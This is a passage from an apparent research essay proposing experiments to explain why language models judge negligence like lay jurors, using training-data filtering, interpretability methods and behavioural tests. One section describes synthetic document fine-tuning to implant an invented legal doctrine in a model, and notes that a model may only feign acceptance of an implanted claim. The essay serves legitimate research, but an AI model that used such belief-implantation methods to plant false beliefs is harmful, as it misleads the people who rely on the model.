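Retraining avoids having to estimate influence. Researchers would use a classifier to find and remove legal and economic text, train one model on what remains and another on the full dataset, and give both models Jaeger's vignettes.

Researchers have already filtered other subjects out of training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this with dangerous biological knowledge, and its stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those used in a final phase. The filtered models trained on the remaining text slightly more than once to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens. Removing legal texts from a collection like *The Pile* would be a similar-sized task, since court opinions make up 6% of its text.

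Choosing what to remove is harder. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their results suggest that models can learn a lot from short passages inside documents about something else, so they filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Legal ideas also appear in such passages. A newspaper may quote a judge's instructions, and someone in a forum may explain the Hand formula halfway through an argument about a fallen tree. Deleting the whole thread would also delete the ordinary people's judgments that the experiment needs to keep.

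A good experiment would also train a model without everyday arguments about fault, and another with the same amount of text removed at random.

| Text removed | Expected result if the model recites legal and economic texts | Expected result if it learned from ordinary people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and economic texts | Commonness and cost effects shrink | Commonness effect hardly changes |
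| Everyday arguments about fault | Both effects hardly change | Commonness effect shrinks |
| The same amount of random text | Both effects hardly change | Both effects hardly change |

Removing only economic texts would test the cost effect separately.

The results could still be hard to interpret, because a model may learn the same thing from several sources. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a study that removed every example of a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days". Models learned it anyway from related constructions. Likewise, if a commonness effect survived the removal of legal text, that would show that legal text isn't necessary for it, but the effect might still have come from legal text in a model trained on both kinds.

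The experiment is also expensive because researchers would need to train at least four models, each large enough to follow a story containing a percentage and several sums of money.

### Teaching a model an invented doctrine

Training an existing model on additional text takes less compute. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true. Researchers then train another model on them. The main experiments in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents for each false claim and trained on each document once.

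For negligence, the documents could describe a rule under which courts are more lenient with a company that skips a precaution most of its rivals take, because the rivals' care already protects the public. This reverses the usual role of custom. Researchers would then ask the model to state the rule and to judge Jaeger's cases. If it stated the rule correctly but was still harsher when the precaution was common, that would be strong evidence that its verdicts don't come from reciting doctrine. If its verdicts reversed, that would show that doctrine can control them, though it wouldn't prove that real doctrine had done so before.

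The test would be more informative with a second set of documents in which ordinary people judge accidents according to the reversed pattern but nobody states a rule. Researchers could then see whether a model's verdicts respond more to a stated doctrine or to examples of lay judgment.

The two sets of documents would need careful matching. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models adopt false claims mainly when the documents agree with one another and state the claim directly, and that realism and credible-sounding institutions matter much less. An invented rule repeated consistently in 10,000 documents could therefore have more effect than real negligence law, on which judges and scholars disagree. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that moralising text changed a model's reasoning about animal welfare more than concrete descriptions of the same scenarios did. If the lay documents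 contained blunter condemnation than the legal ones, they might have more effect for that reason alone.

A model that repeats the invented rule may not have accepted it either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model may be playing a role, or may use an implanted claim only in some contexts. Researchers should therefore also test whether the model applies the rule outside a courtroom, for instance to the neighbour who never cleared the ice from his steps.

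### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers train models only on text from before a certain year. If the text ends before 1947, it can't include the Hand formula or the law and economics literature that developed around it. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, TypewriterLM, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes another. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which is about models trained on old Polish text, also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoffs.

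| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Tokens of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | Before 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| Ranke-4B | Between 1913 and 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion |

The idea of weighing risks against benefits is older than Hand's formula, so 1947 doesn't cleanly separate texts that contain the idea from texts that don't. In 1915, the legal scholar Henry Terry proposed judging a risk partly by its size and partly by the value of what the person taking it hoped to achieve. The first Restatement of Torts, in 1934, called a risk unreasonable if it outweighed the usefulness of the act. The latest version of Ranke-4B could have learned from both texts, while the earliest could not have learned from either. If only the latest version showed a cost effect, legal writing from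 the years between the two versions' training cutoffs would be one possible source.

No such cutoff removes the legal doctrine on ordinary conduct, since the court in Menlove's case was already asking about "ordinary prudence" in 1837. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, report that Talkie's training text includes case law. Researchers can therefore use models trained on old text to test whether the cost effect comes from modern economic writing, but not whether the commonness effect comes from legal doctrine.

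A model with a more recent cutoff would help rule out contamination. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The 2020 version can't have been trained on Jaeger's 2021 article, so a commonness effect in that model could not come from memorizing it.

Yakura and colleagues used Talkie to study people's moral beliefs, not how the model judges. They had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and then predict whether that model would call morally contested situations good, bad or neither. People tend to think that earlier generations were more moral than people today, and this belief weakened more among those who had used Talkie than among those who had used GPT-5.5.

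The study shows that Talkie can give moral evaluations, and anyone could test it on negligence cases because its base and chat versions are both openly licensed (Willison, 2026). The burning barn vignette would need the least rewriting. Others would need more, because Talkie's training texts end in 1930 and don't mention computer monitors, and a $5 million explosion would have been a far greater disaster then.

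Yakura and colleagues say such experiments need a cutoff that holds in the chat version as well as the base model, and a comparison model that differs only in its cutoff. They say no such comparison model exists yet. Talkie is smaller than leading current models, so if cost didn't affect its verdicts, the reason might be that it is worse at arithmetic. Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1930 is no substitute, because later knowledge leaks into its answers. Talkie's verdicts also wouldn't show what jurors thought in 1930.

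A model's training text can also become sparse before its cutoff date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese on chronicles that historians compiled after its cutoff. The chronicles became gradually harder for the model to predict, starting with events before 1840, because its training text contained less about the final decades before the cutoff. A model with a 1946 cutoff might likewise have been trained on very little text about the 1934 Restatement.

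### Which parts of a model produce a moral judgment

Researchers can also look for the parts of a model that affect its verdict. They usually study attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two nearly identical texts, copy one head's output from the first run into the second, and measure how much the answer changes. If it changes a lot, that head carries some of the information that differs between the two texts.

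*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) is the most careful study of this kind on moral judgment. The researchers examined 14 open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, using pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. They measured how much more each model favoured positive words like "acceptable" for the better version. They had already identified ten heads in each model that mattered especially for moral answers. They then tested these heads on other kinds of judgment, such as whether it is wise to check a tent before a camping trip or polite to greet the host at a party.

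To compare the heads fairly, they divided the size of each head's effect by the total for all heads on the same pair:

share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effects of all heads|.

If copying one head changes the answer by 0.02 and the effects of all heads add up to 0.10, that head's share is 20%. Without converting effects to shares, nearly every head in the base models looked "moral", because the moral pairs produced larger effects than the original comparison pairs throughout the model.

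The ten heads had the same share for moral judgments as for judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The ratio was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Switching the heads off removed about a fifth to a quarter of the model's preference for the better version. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics test, it removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while switching off ten random heads removed 1% to 3%.

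Moral verdicts in these models therefore depend on identifiable parts, but those parts also help the models judge bad manners and distinguish winning a raffle from losing one, where nobody has done anything wrong. If judgments of negligence work the same way, the commonness effect could come from a general ability to tell good from bad rather than a separate moral sense.

The models have information about which judgments are moral. When asked to complete a phrase by saying what it was "a matter of", they gave the same category as human raters 81% to 92% of the time. But this information had little effect on the verdicts of seven of the eight models tested, where removing it weakened moral preferences by only 2% to 11%.

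### Changing features and changing answers

Researchers also look for features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that seem to correspond to a concept. Features are easy to mislabel. Liga and colleagues found that many features that seemed to detect morality mostly detected the word "morally", responding almost as strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to a phrase about cruelty. Similarly, a feature labeled "negligence" could be detecting the phrase "duty of care".

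Steering gives stronger evidence than a label. Researchers add a pattern to the model's internal activity and see whether its answers change. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* did this for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The pattern for each concern was the model's average activity on scenarios about that concern minus its average activity on other scenarios. Adding more of a pattern made models agree more with questionnaire statements about the same concern, and subtracting it made them agree less. The change was roughly proportional to the amount added or subtracted in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

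*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise identified features linked to altruistic choices and changed the choices by manipulating those features. These results show that internal patterns can influence moral answers, but not which patterns matter when a model judges an accident, since agreeing that compassion is important is quite different from deciding whether a company should have bought safer trucks.

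The closest work on legal concepts, *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026), covers 26 facts that matter in trade secret disputes, such as whether a company took any security measures. A simple classifier detected almost perfectly from three models' internal activity whether a passage contained each fact. But a classifier that only counted words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the models may have represented either the legal concept or just the wording. Zhang and Ashley also didn't test whether changing the internal activity changed a legal judgment.

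Whether a precaution was cost-justified would be a better concept to look for, because researchers can write cases in which word counts don't reveal the answer. They could use the same words in every case and vary B, P and L so that no single figure shows whether B is less than P × L. If a classifier could still predict the answer from the model's activity, the model would have to be combining the figures. Researchers could then remove that information from the activity and see whether the cost effect disappeared.

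### Comparing lay and legal framings

Nobody appears to have tested whether models use the same parts to judge carelessness in everyday and legal language. Jaeger's vignettes would suit such a test well because their versions differ in only one or two facts. Researchers could copy each attention head's output from the 90% version of the truck case into the 10% version and measure how far the verdict moves towards "negligent". They could do the same with the two costs.

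They would then repeat both measurements with an everyday question, such as "Was the company careless?", and a legal one, such as "Did the company breach its duty of care?" If the same heads carried the commonness effect in both, the model would probably be using common practice in the same way for both kinds of question. If the legal question involved different heads and produced a larger cost effect, that would support the idea that models learn lay and expert ways of judging separately and that the prompt determines which one they use.

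The comparison would need the precautions that Liga and colleagues took. Heads picked because they matter for legal questions will tend to look specialised in them, partly by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the heads using some stories and test them on others, and also repeat the selection starting from the everyday questions.

The method may also work less well on verdicts than on phrases. When Liga and colleagues made models choose between two labelled options, their ten heads mattered more than every random set of heads in only six or seven of the 14 models. Choosing between "negligent" and "not negligent" could be a similar task.

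### Why a feature is not evidence of a human process

If switching off the attention heads that carry the 90% figure to the verdict removed the commonness effect, researchers would know where the effect happens but not why common practice counts against the defendant. The same heads could be involved whether the model applies a legal rule or infers that a popular precaution must be cheap.

Further experiments could remove the model's information about cheapness. If the commonness effect also disappeared, the model was probably inferring something about cost. This would still be a finding only about the model, because researchers can't copy activity from one juror's brain into another's to make a matching measurement in people. Psychologists still disagree about whether human moral judgment is a domain of its own or part of a general capacity for judging conduct, and Liga and colleagues say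 their results don't favour either side.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that models can judge as people do while attributing different motives to those involved. For example, a model might condemn Dolman Transportation as often as jurors do, but because it calculates that the trucks were a bad bargain, while the jurors think the company was greedy.

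## Tests of behaviour that would separate the explanations

The seven tests below need only a model's answers, so researchers can also run them on closed models such as Claude and Gemini. Tracing a judgment to training texts or attention heads requires more access.

| Test | If models absorbed lay judgment | If they recite legal or economic texts | If they recall studies or follow hints | If post-training or role-play shapes the pattern |
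|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary commonness and cost over many values | Commonness offsets cost at about the human rate | Economics: ratings jump where B = PL. Doctrine: both factors count | Any conspicuous figure moves ratings | Base and chat versions differ |
| Repeat the human study with more people | People turn out to weigh cost somewhat | People hardly weigh cost | No prediction | No prediction |
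| New stories, no percentages | Commonness effect survives | Doctrine: it survives. Economics: little effect | It shrinks or disappears | Base and chat versions differ |
| Lawsuit, blame or advice | Answers change only as people's do | Legal rules count most in the lawsuit | Effects are largest in the lawsuit | Advice is the most cautious |
| Doctor or tug captain | The two differ only as they do for people | Doctrine: custom counts more for the doctor. Economics: no difference | No difference | No clear prediction |
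| Company did a cost-benefit analysis | Harsher | Economics: no harsher. Doctrine: little change | Harsher, if the model knows the studies | Harsher in the chat version |
| Personas, places and languages | Default answers resemble lay people's | Default answers resemble experts' and follow local law | Little change with local law | Answers change greatly with the persona |

Researchers can predict few of these patterns from post-training alone, because developers could in principle train a model to show almost any of them. Researchers would therefore need to run each test on both a base model and its chat version.

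### Trading commonness against cost

Arbel's experiment used two values of commonness and two of cost, which can't show how ratings change in between. A fuller version could use shares of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on up to 100%, and costs from one-eighth of the expected loss to eight times it. Jaeger suggested evenly spaced percentages for the next human study too. Researchers could then fit the equation

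rating = a + bC − k log₂(B/PL) + sJ,

where C is the percentage of others who would have taken the precaution, and J is 1 if the precaution was cost-justified and 0 if it was not. The number b is the effect of one percentage point of commonness, k is the effect of doubling the cost, and s is the size of any sudden jump where the cost passes the expected loss.

k divided by b is the rise in commonness, in percentage points, that offsets a doubling of cost. If s is zero, the published results give a rough estimate. With personas, Arbel's models rated negligence 9.71 points higher when commonness rose by 80 percentage points, so b is 9.71/80, or 0.121. Their ratings fell by 4.41 points when the cost tripled. Tripling is 1.58 doublings, so k is 4.41/1.58, or about 2.8. A rise of about 23 percentage points in the share of companies taking the precaution would therefore offset a doubling of its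 cost.

| | Effect of one percentage point of commonness | Effect of doubling the cost | Percentage points that offset a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger's participants, Experiment One | 0.062 | 0.70 | 11 |
| Arbel's models, with personas | 0.121 | 2.8 | 23 |
| Arbel's models, default mode | 0.106 | 4.3 | 40 |

The human figure is very uncertain. It would be 26 if the cost effect were at the top of its 95% interval, and it is about zero in Experiment Two. So the models with personas could have been trading off the two factors at the same rate as humans, but the models in default mode probably were not. If the equation fits, this rate doesn't depend on how far apart the experimenter sets the values, while a comparison of raw effects does.

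A judge who applied the Hand formula strictly would have a large s and a k of zero. Testing only two cost values can't distinguish that judge from one who gradually becomes more lenient as cost rises. If many values were tested, a smooth slope with no jump would be strong evidence against economic recital. Finding that either commonness or cost had no effect would cast serious doubt on doctrinal recital. A rate well above the human rate would count against absorbed lay judgment.

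A more distinctive test would vary P and L separately. A 1% chance of a $5 million loss and a 50% chance of a $100,000 loss both give a PL of $50,000, so the Hand formula treats them alike. Jaeger's 2025 participants gave probability extra weight, so people should be harsher in the second case. A model that was equally harsh in both would be applying the formula rather than judging as people do. A model that was harsher in the second case would be less decisive evidence, because some judges also emphasise probability and the model could be reciting them. In Bolton v. Stone, Lord Oaksey said that a careful man takes precautions against risks that are "reasonably likely to happen".

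The main confound is conformity to any stated majority. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) measures this by putting a note before each question saying that authorities or a majority favoured one answer, and varying how strong the note is and whether it is helpful or misleading. A negligence study could add a similar note about how other jurors voted, along with an irrelevant figure, such as 90% of hauliers painting their cabs white. A model that ignored both but responded to the share of hauliers buying safer trucks would not simply be conforming to any stated majority.

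Researchers should also fit the equation to the probability of a negligence verdict, because ratings can't go above 21. A model that already gives 20 can become only slightly harsher, which would make its b and k look too small.

### A larger human study

We can use the published figures to estimate how many people Arbel's proposed rerun of Jaeger's experiment would need. In Experiment One, the estimated cost effect was 1.106 points, and its standard error, the amount the estimate would typically vary between samples of 99 people, was about 0.733 points.

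To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). The standard error must therefore fall to 1.106/2.8, or 0.395. Since it shrinks with the square root of the number of people, the study needs

n = 99 × (0.733/0.395)² ≈ 340.

A sample of 340 people is about three and a half times the original and easily affordable online, but it would be too small if the true effect is smaller. The average cost effect in Jaeger's first two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, is only about 0.4 points. Detecting that would take more than 2,500 people.

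The study is unlikely to find a human cost effect as large as the models' 4.41 points, because the interval from Experiment One ends at 2.56. It could more realistically test whether people give cost the same weight relative to commonness as the models with personas do. With a commonness effect of 4.98, that would require a human cost effect of about 2.3 points, which a sample of 340 could usually distinguish from 1.1.

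An effect near 2.3 in the new human data would remove much of the evidence that models with personas learned about cost from legal texts. A precise estimate near zero would make it hard to argue that those models got their cost effect from ordinary people. The new data would also help test the recall explanation if researchers tested models before publishing the data. If people did weigh cost and the models matched them, the models could not be following the claim in Jaeger's 2021 abstract that cost never mattered. We can't learn anything about post-training from the human results alone.

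One useful experiment would give half the participants an individual defendant instead of a company. Another would leave out the information about common practice for half of them, because Jaeger suspects it overpowers the effect of cost. These comparisons would need more participants. Detecting a 1.1-point difference between two groups' cost effects would take about 680 people in each group, or 1,360 in total.

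The most obvious confound is the jury instruction's reference to "ordinary care", although Jaeger cites research suggesting that the exact wording usually makes little difference. A newer problem is that online participants may paste the cases into a chatbot, which would make human judgments look more like the models' than they are.

Short written cases may not represent trials well. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* warns that mock-jury experiments can be less informative about real juries when they leave out cross-examination or rely on college students. However, Jaeger cites a review that found little sign that realism or the choice of participants systematically changes the conclusions. Resemblance to a trial matters more for predicting real verdicts than for comparing models with people who read the same text.

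### New stories without percentages

A test could use new stories, so that models would not recognise Jaeger's vignettes, and show common practice through indirect signs instead of a conspicuous percentage. In one version of a story, a dealer has a waiting list for the reinforced trucks, and Dolman's drivers joke that they are the last in the state to drive the old kind. In the other version, the dealer has yet to sell a reinforced truck.

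Models can probably infer from such details what most companies do, given how well they predicted norms in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. If commonness still stopped affecting a model's judgments, that would count against both the explanation that the model absorbed lay judgment and the explanation that it recites doctrine, since neither should depend on seeing "90%". If the effect remained, the model would not be relying on the percentage or on Jaeger's wording, but it could still be applying a remembered conclusion about how people judge.

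The study by Patel and colleagues allows a rough version of this test, because thirteen of its questions came from Tobia's published work and twelve were new. For each question, they report the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of human and model answers, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. The gap averages 0.36 for the older questions and 0.38 for the new ones, assuming the older ones come first in the list, as they appear to. The models therefore matched people about equally well whether or not the question had been published with human answers. This is mild evidence against recall, although the questions are about amounts rather than blame.

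Indirect signs of how common a precaution is can also introduce a confound. If nobody is buying the reinforced trucks, people and models may infer that the trucks are unreliable or poor value. Before the main experiment, researchers should ask separate groups of people and separate model sessions to estimate how many companies buy the trucks, how well they work and what they cost. They could then keep only pairs of stories that differ in the estimated number of buyers but not in the other two estimates.

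The new stories could also include cases in which people misjudge what others do. Jaeger notes that people often overestimate what others can see, so they may believe that nearly any driver would have noticed a cyclist whom many would have missed. Researchers could ask a model what share of drivers would have noticed the cyclist, then ask in a separate session whether this driver was negligent. If the model gave a realistic share and excused the driver, it would be judging by common practice, though its verdict would differ from ordinary people's. If it gave a realistic share but condemned the driver as harshly as people do, it would more likely have learned their verdicts directly.

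New stories also need to control for the defendant's motive. *Framing negligence* (Choshen-Hillel, Guttel and Harel, 2022) found that people are more lenient towards someone who caused harm while avoiding a loss than towards someone who was seeking a gain, and that they give efficiency more weight when the defendant was avoiding a loss. The Hand formula treats a farmer who saves $5,000 of fruit from pests the same as one who grows an extra $5,000 of fruit.

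This makes motive a useful test in itself. A model that showed both effects in new stories would be following a pattern that economics texts don't teach. It would be harder to rule out that the model was reciting legal doctrine, because it could have learned the pattern from judicial opinions. Choshen-Hillel and colleagues suggest that the same pattern may explain why courts seem inconsistent about efficiency.

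### A lawsuit, a question of blame and advice to a friend

The same facts about the trucks, including the figures for cost, risk and common practice, could be presented in three versions. In the lawsuit version, Pendleton sues Dolman and the model decides whether the company was negligent. In the blame version, nobody sues, and the model says how far the company was at fault. In the advice version, a friend who runs a haulage company asks which trucks to buy.

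If models have separate legal and everyday ways of judging, the cost effect should be largest in the lawsuit version. An effect of the same size in all three versions would count against the idea that the courtroom setting makes models recite legal texts. If models are recalling the case as Jaeger published it, the effect should also be largest in the lawsuit, so an equally large effect in the advice version would count against recall. Training a chatbot to be careful should make its advice especially cautious, so if post-training explains the pattern, the chat model should recommend the reinforced trucks more often than the base model does, whatever they cost.

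A model that has absorbed lay judgment wouldn't necessarily give the same answer in all three versions, because people may not either. Jaeger distinguishes between the ideas of reasonableness that jurors apply, that people use in everyday life, and that judges express in their opinions. Researchers would therefore need to collect people's answers to each version and look for changes in the model's answers that don't appear in people's.

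Advice and verdicts also differ in timing. The friend has not yet had an accident, but the jurors know that Pendleton was burned. Jaeger cites studies showing that people judge the same precaution more harshly once they know that harm followed. To separate timing from legal language, researchers could add a version in which nobody has been hurt yet and a safety inspector asks whether the company is being careless.

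Single words such as "negligent" or "blame" could also cause a difference, much as the word "morally" activated features that appeared to be moral. Liga and colleagues built their moral and non-moral phrases from the same sentence templates and matched them closely for length and for the size and position of the changed words. To guard against this, a negligence study should likewise keep the facts word for word the same and use several wordings of each question.

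No published study appears to compare all three versions, although *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compares models' judgments of what is right with their own decisions.

### Doctors and tug captains

In medical malpractice, the branch of negligence law that covers careless treatment, American courts have traditionally treated the medical profession's customs as the standard of care, whereas in other negligence cases custom is only evidence of care. A doctor who followed accepted practice was not negligent, even if a jury would have thought the practice too lax. In England, Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957) similarly protected a doctor who acted in line with a responsible body of medical opinion. The usual justification is that judges and jurors don't know enough medicine to second-guess the profession.

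The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington state case. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under forty for glaucoma, because the disease was very rare at that age. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to it in her early thirties. The court held her doctors negligent despite the custom, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and it quoted Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*. Many American courts have since moved towards asking what a reasonable doctor would do, but custom still usually carries more weight in medicine than elsewhere.

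A test could compare judgments of a doctor who omits a scan with judgments of a tug captain who omits an equipment check, using the same percentages and sums of money. Both are experts, but under *The T.J. Hooper* the captain's trade cannot set its own standard of care. If people defer to the common practice of experts in any field, they should do so for both defendants.

A model reciting legal doctrine should show a larger commonness effect for the doctor than for the captain, and cost should matter less. If the model's effect were 6 points for the captain and 12 for the doctor, while people's was 5 for both, the model's 6-point difference would be good evidence of legal learning. If the model's effect were the same for both professions, that would count against doctrinal recital. A large difference would count against economic recital, which predicts none. It would also count against the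 idea that the model is simply repeating Jaeger's general conclusion, which doesn't distinguish between professions.

The explanation that the model absorbed lay judgment would fail if the model's extra deference to medical custom were clearly greater than people's, or if people showed such deference and the model didn't. Human data are essential to this test because people may trust doctors more than sailors for reasons unrelated to law, and a model could have learned that trust from what people write. This is the main confound, and comparing the model only with the legal rule would not reveal it.

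Some courts protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession, so 10% of doctors omitting a scan might be enough for a defence. Shares of 1% and 99% would make the legal prediction clearer. The doctor in Jaeger's fourth experiment in 2021 would not work for this test, because he made his mistake through a lapse rather than by choosing to follow accepted practice.

### A company that did the calculation

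This test uses two versions of a case with the same figures and the same conduct by the company, but in one version the company's analysts compare the cost of the safer trucks with the expected loss before it decides. Under the Hand formula, making that comparison should not count against the company. Lay jurors in Viscusi's studies punished companies for such analysis, so a model that has learned lay judgment should rate the company more harshly in that version.

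If the model became no harsher, that would be evidence against its having absorbed lay judgment, while a much harsher response would be evidence against its reciting economic texts. It is less clear how a model following legal doctrine would respond. An analysis can show that a company knew about a danger, which may matter more to whether it was reckless and deserves punishment than to whether it was negligent. Researchers should therefore ask about negligence and punishment separately, because a model that condemned the analysis only when asked about punishment could be following doctrine.

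This test does not separate lay judgment from post-training well. Raters who dislike putting a price on injuries could teach a chatbot the same reaction, so testing a base model is particularly important here. If a base model's answers were as critical of the analysis as the chat version's, the raters would not be needed to explain the reaction. Recall is also a problem, because Viscusi's results have been in print for more than twenty years and the cost-benefit memo associated with the Ford Pinto, a car notorious for fuel-tank fires, is famous. Changing the facts of the case would help only partly, since any company that prices injuries resembles Ford.

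The company also seems more deliberate in the version with the cost-benefit analysis. The safety review and consultants in Jaeger's original Dolman vignette may already suggest such an analysis to some readers. New versions should remove both details and compare the cost-benefit analysis with an equally long review that involves no money, such as a study of past accidents. If the model objected to both reviews, it would be reacting to the company's knowledge of the danger.

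Another test could vary only who does the calculation. If people accept the calculation from a neutral narrator, as they seemed to in Jaeger's 2025 experiments, but resent it from the defendant, a model that has learned to judge as they do should show the same difference. A model that simply uses any available result would judge both versions alike.

Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* also compares lay people with legal experts. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service considered a series of accidents, and a sample of state judges were better than the potential jurors at assessing damages and less inclined to demand zero risk. Researchers could check whether a model tolerates more risk when answering as a judge than as a juror.

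### Personas, places and languages

Adding lawyer and economist personas to Arbel's personas of ordinary people would show which group the default assistant most resembles. If commonness and cost affected its judgments most nearly as they affected the lay personas' judgments, the idea that it recites expert texts would lose support. If the effects were closer to those for the lawyer or economist, it would be hard to maintain that the default assistant judges as ordinary people do. If every persona gave very similar answers, that would count against the view that role-play shapes the pattern. It would also cast doubt on the idea that the model is recalling a finding specifically about lay people, because it should apply such a finding less when answering as an economist.

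A model told to be an economist may produce a caricature, talking about cost because the word "economist" suggests it, even if real economists would judge the trucks differently. Real lawyers and economists should therefore judge the same cases. There is reason to expect a mixed pattern from the lawyers, since the law professors surveyed by Martínez and Tobia showed little enthusiasm for efficiency.

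The effects of education could be mistaken for those of legal training. Patel and colleagues found that models' answers were closer to those of graduates than to those of people with less education. They were also closer to the answers of men, white people and people over 45 than to those of other groups. The differences were modest but appeared in every model family. If the default assistant answers like a lawyer, that may only be because lawyers are graduates. Personas of engineers and nurses with as many years of education as the lawyers would help separate the effect of legal training from that of education.

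The tests also need to control for politics. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) simulated jurors with varied profiles in controversial American criminal cases and found that the jurors' ideology and affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. An economist persona that also sounded conservative could therefore be lenient towards a company for reasons unrelated to cost. The study was about defendants' emotional appeals rather than negligence, so it does not estimate how large that effect would be in negligence cases.

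Moving the trial to another state would test knowledge of legal rules without changing the person. A model reciting local doctrine should give cost more weight if Dolman's trial is in Louisiana, which has a cost-benefit instruction, than if it is in Delaware. If the model gave cost the same weight in both states, that would be evidence against its reciting local doctrine, though it could still be reciting American law in general. If cost mattered more in Louisiana for the model but not for people given the same information, lay judgment would not explain the change. A state's name is associated with its people and politics as well as its law, which would probably confound the results, so the comparison should include several other southern states.

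Testing models in different languages would allow a bigger contrast. The German Civil Code defines negligence as a failure to take the care "required" in social dealings, and German lawyers stress that this means necessary care, not usual care. English-language jury instructions mostly use the term "ordinary" care. If models learned the importance of common practice from legal wording, the commonness effect should be smaller when they judge the case in German. An equally large effect in both languages would count against that explanation and fit a more general pattern in lay judgment.

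A smaller effect in German would be harder to interpret, because German speakers may care less about what others do. The model may also rely on patterns it learned mainly from English. Researchers could address the first problem by collecting human answers in both languages. For the second, they could present the German-language case under American law and the English-language case under German law. The model would be drawing on legal knowledge if its answers followed the law rather than the language, whereas local habits of judgment would be the more likely source if they followed the language.
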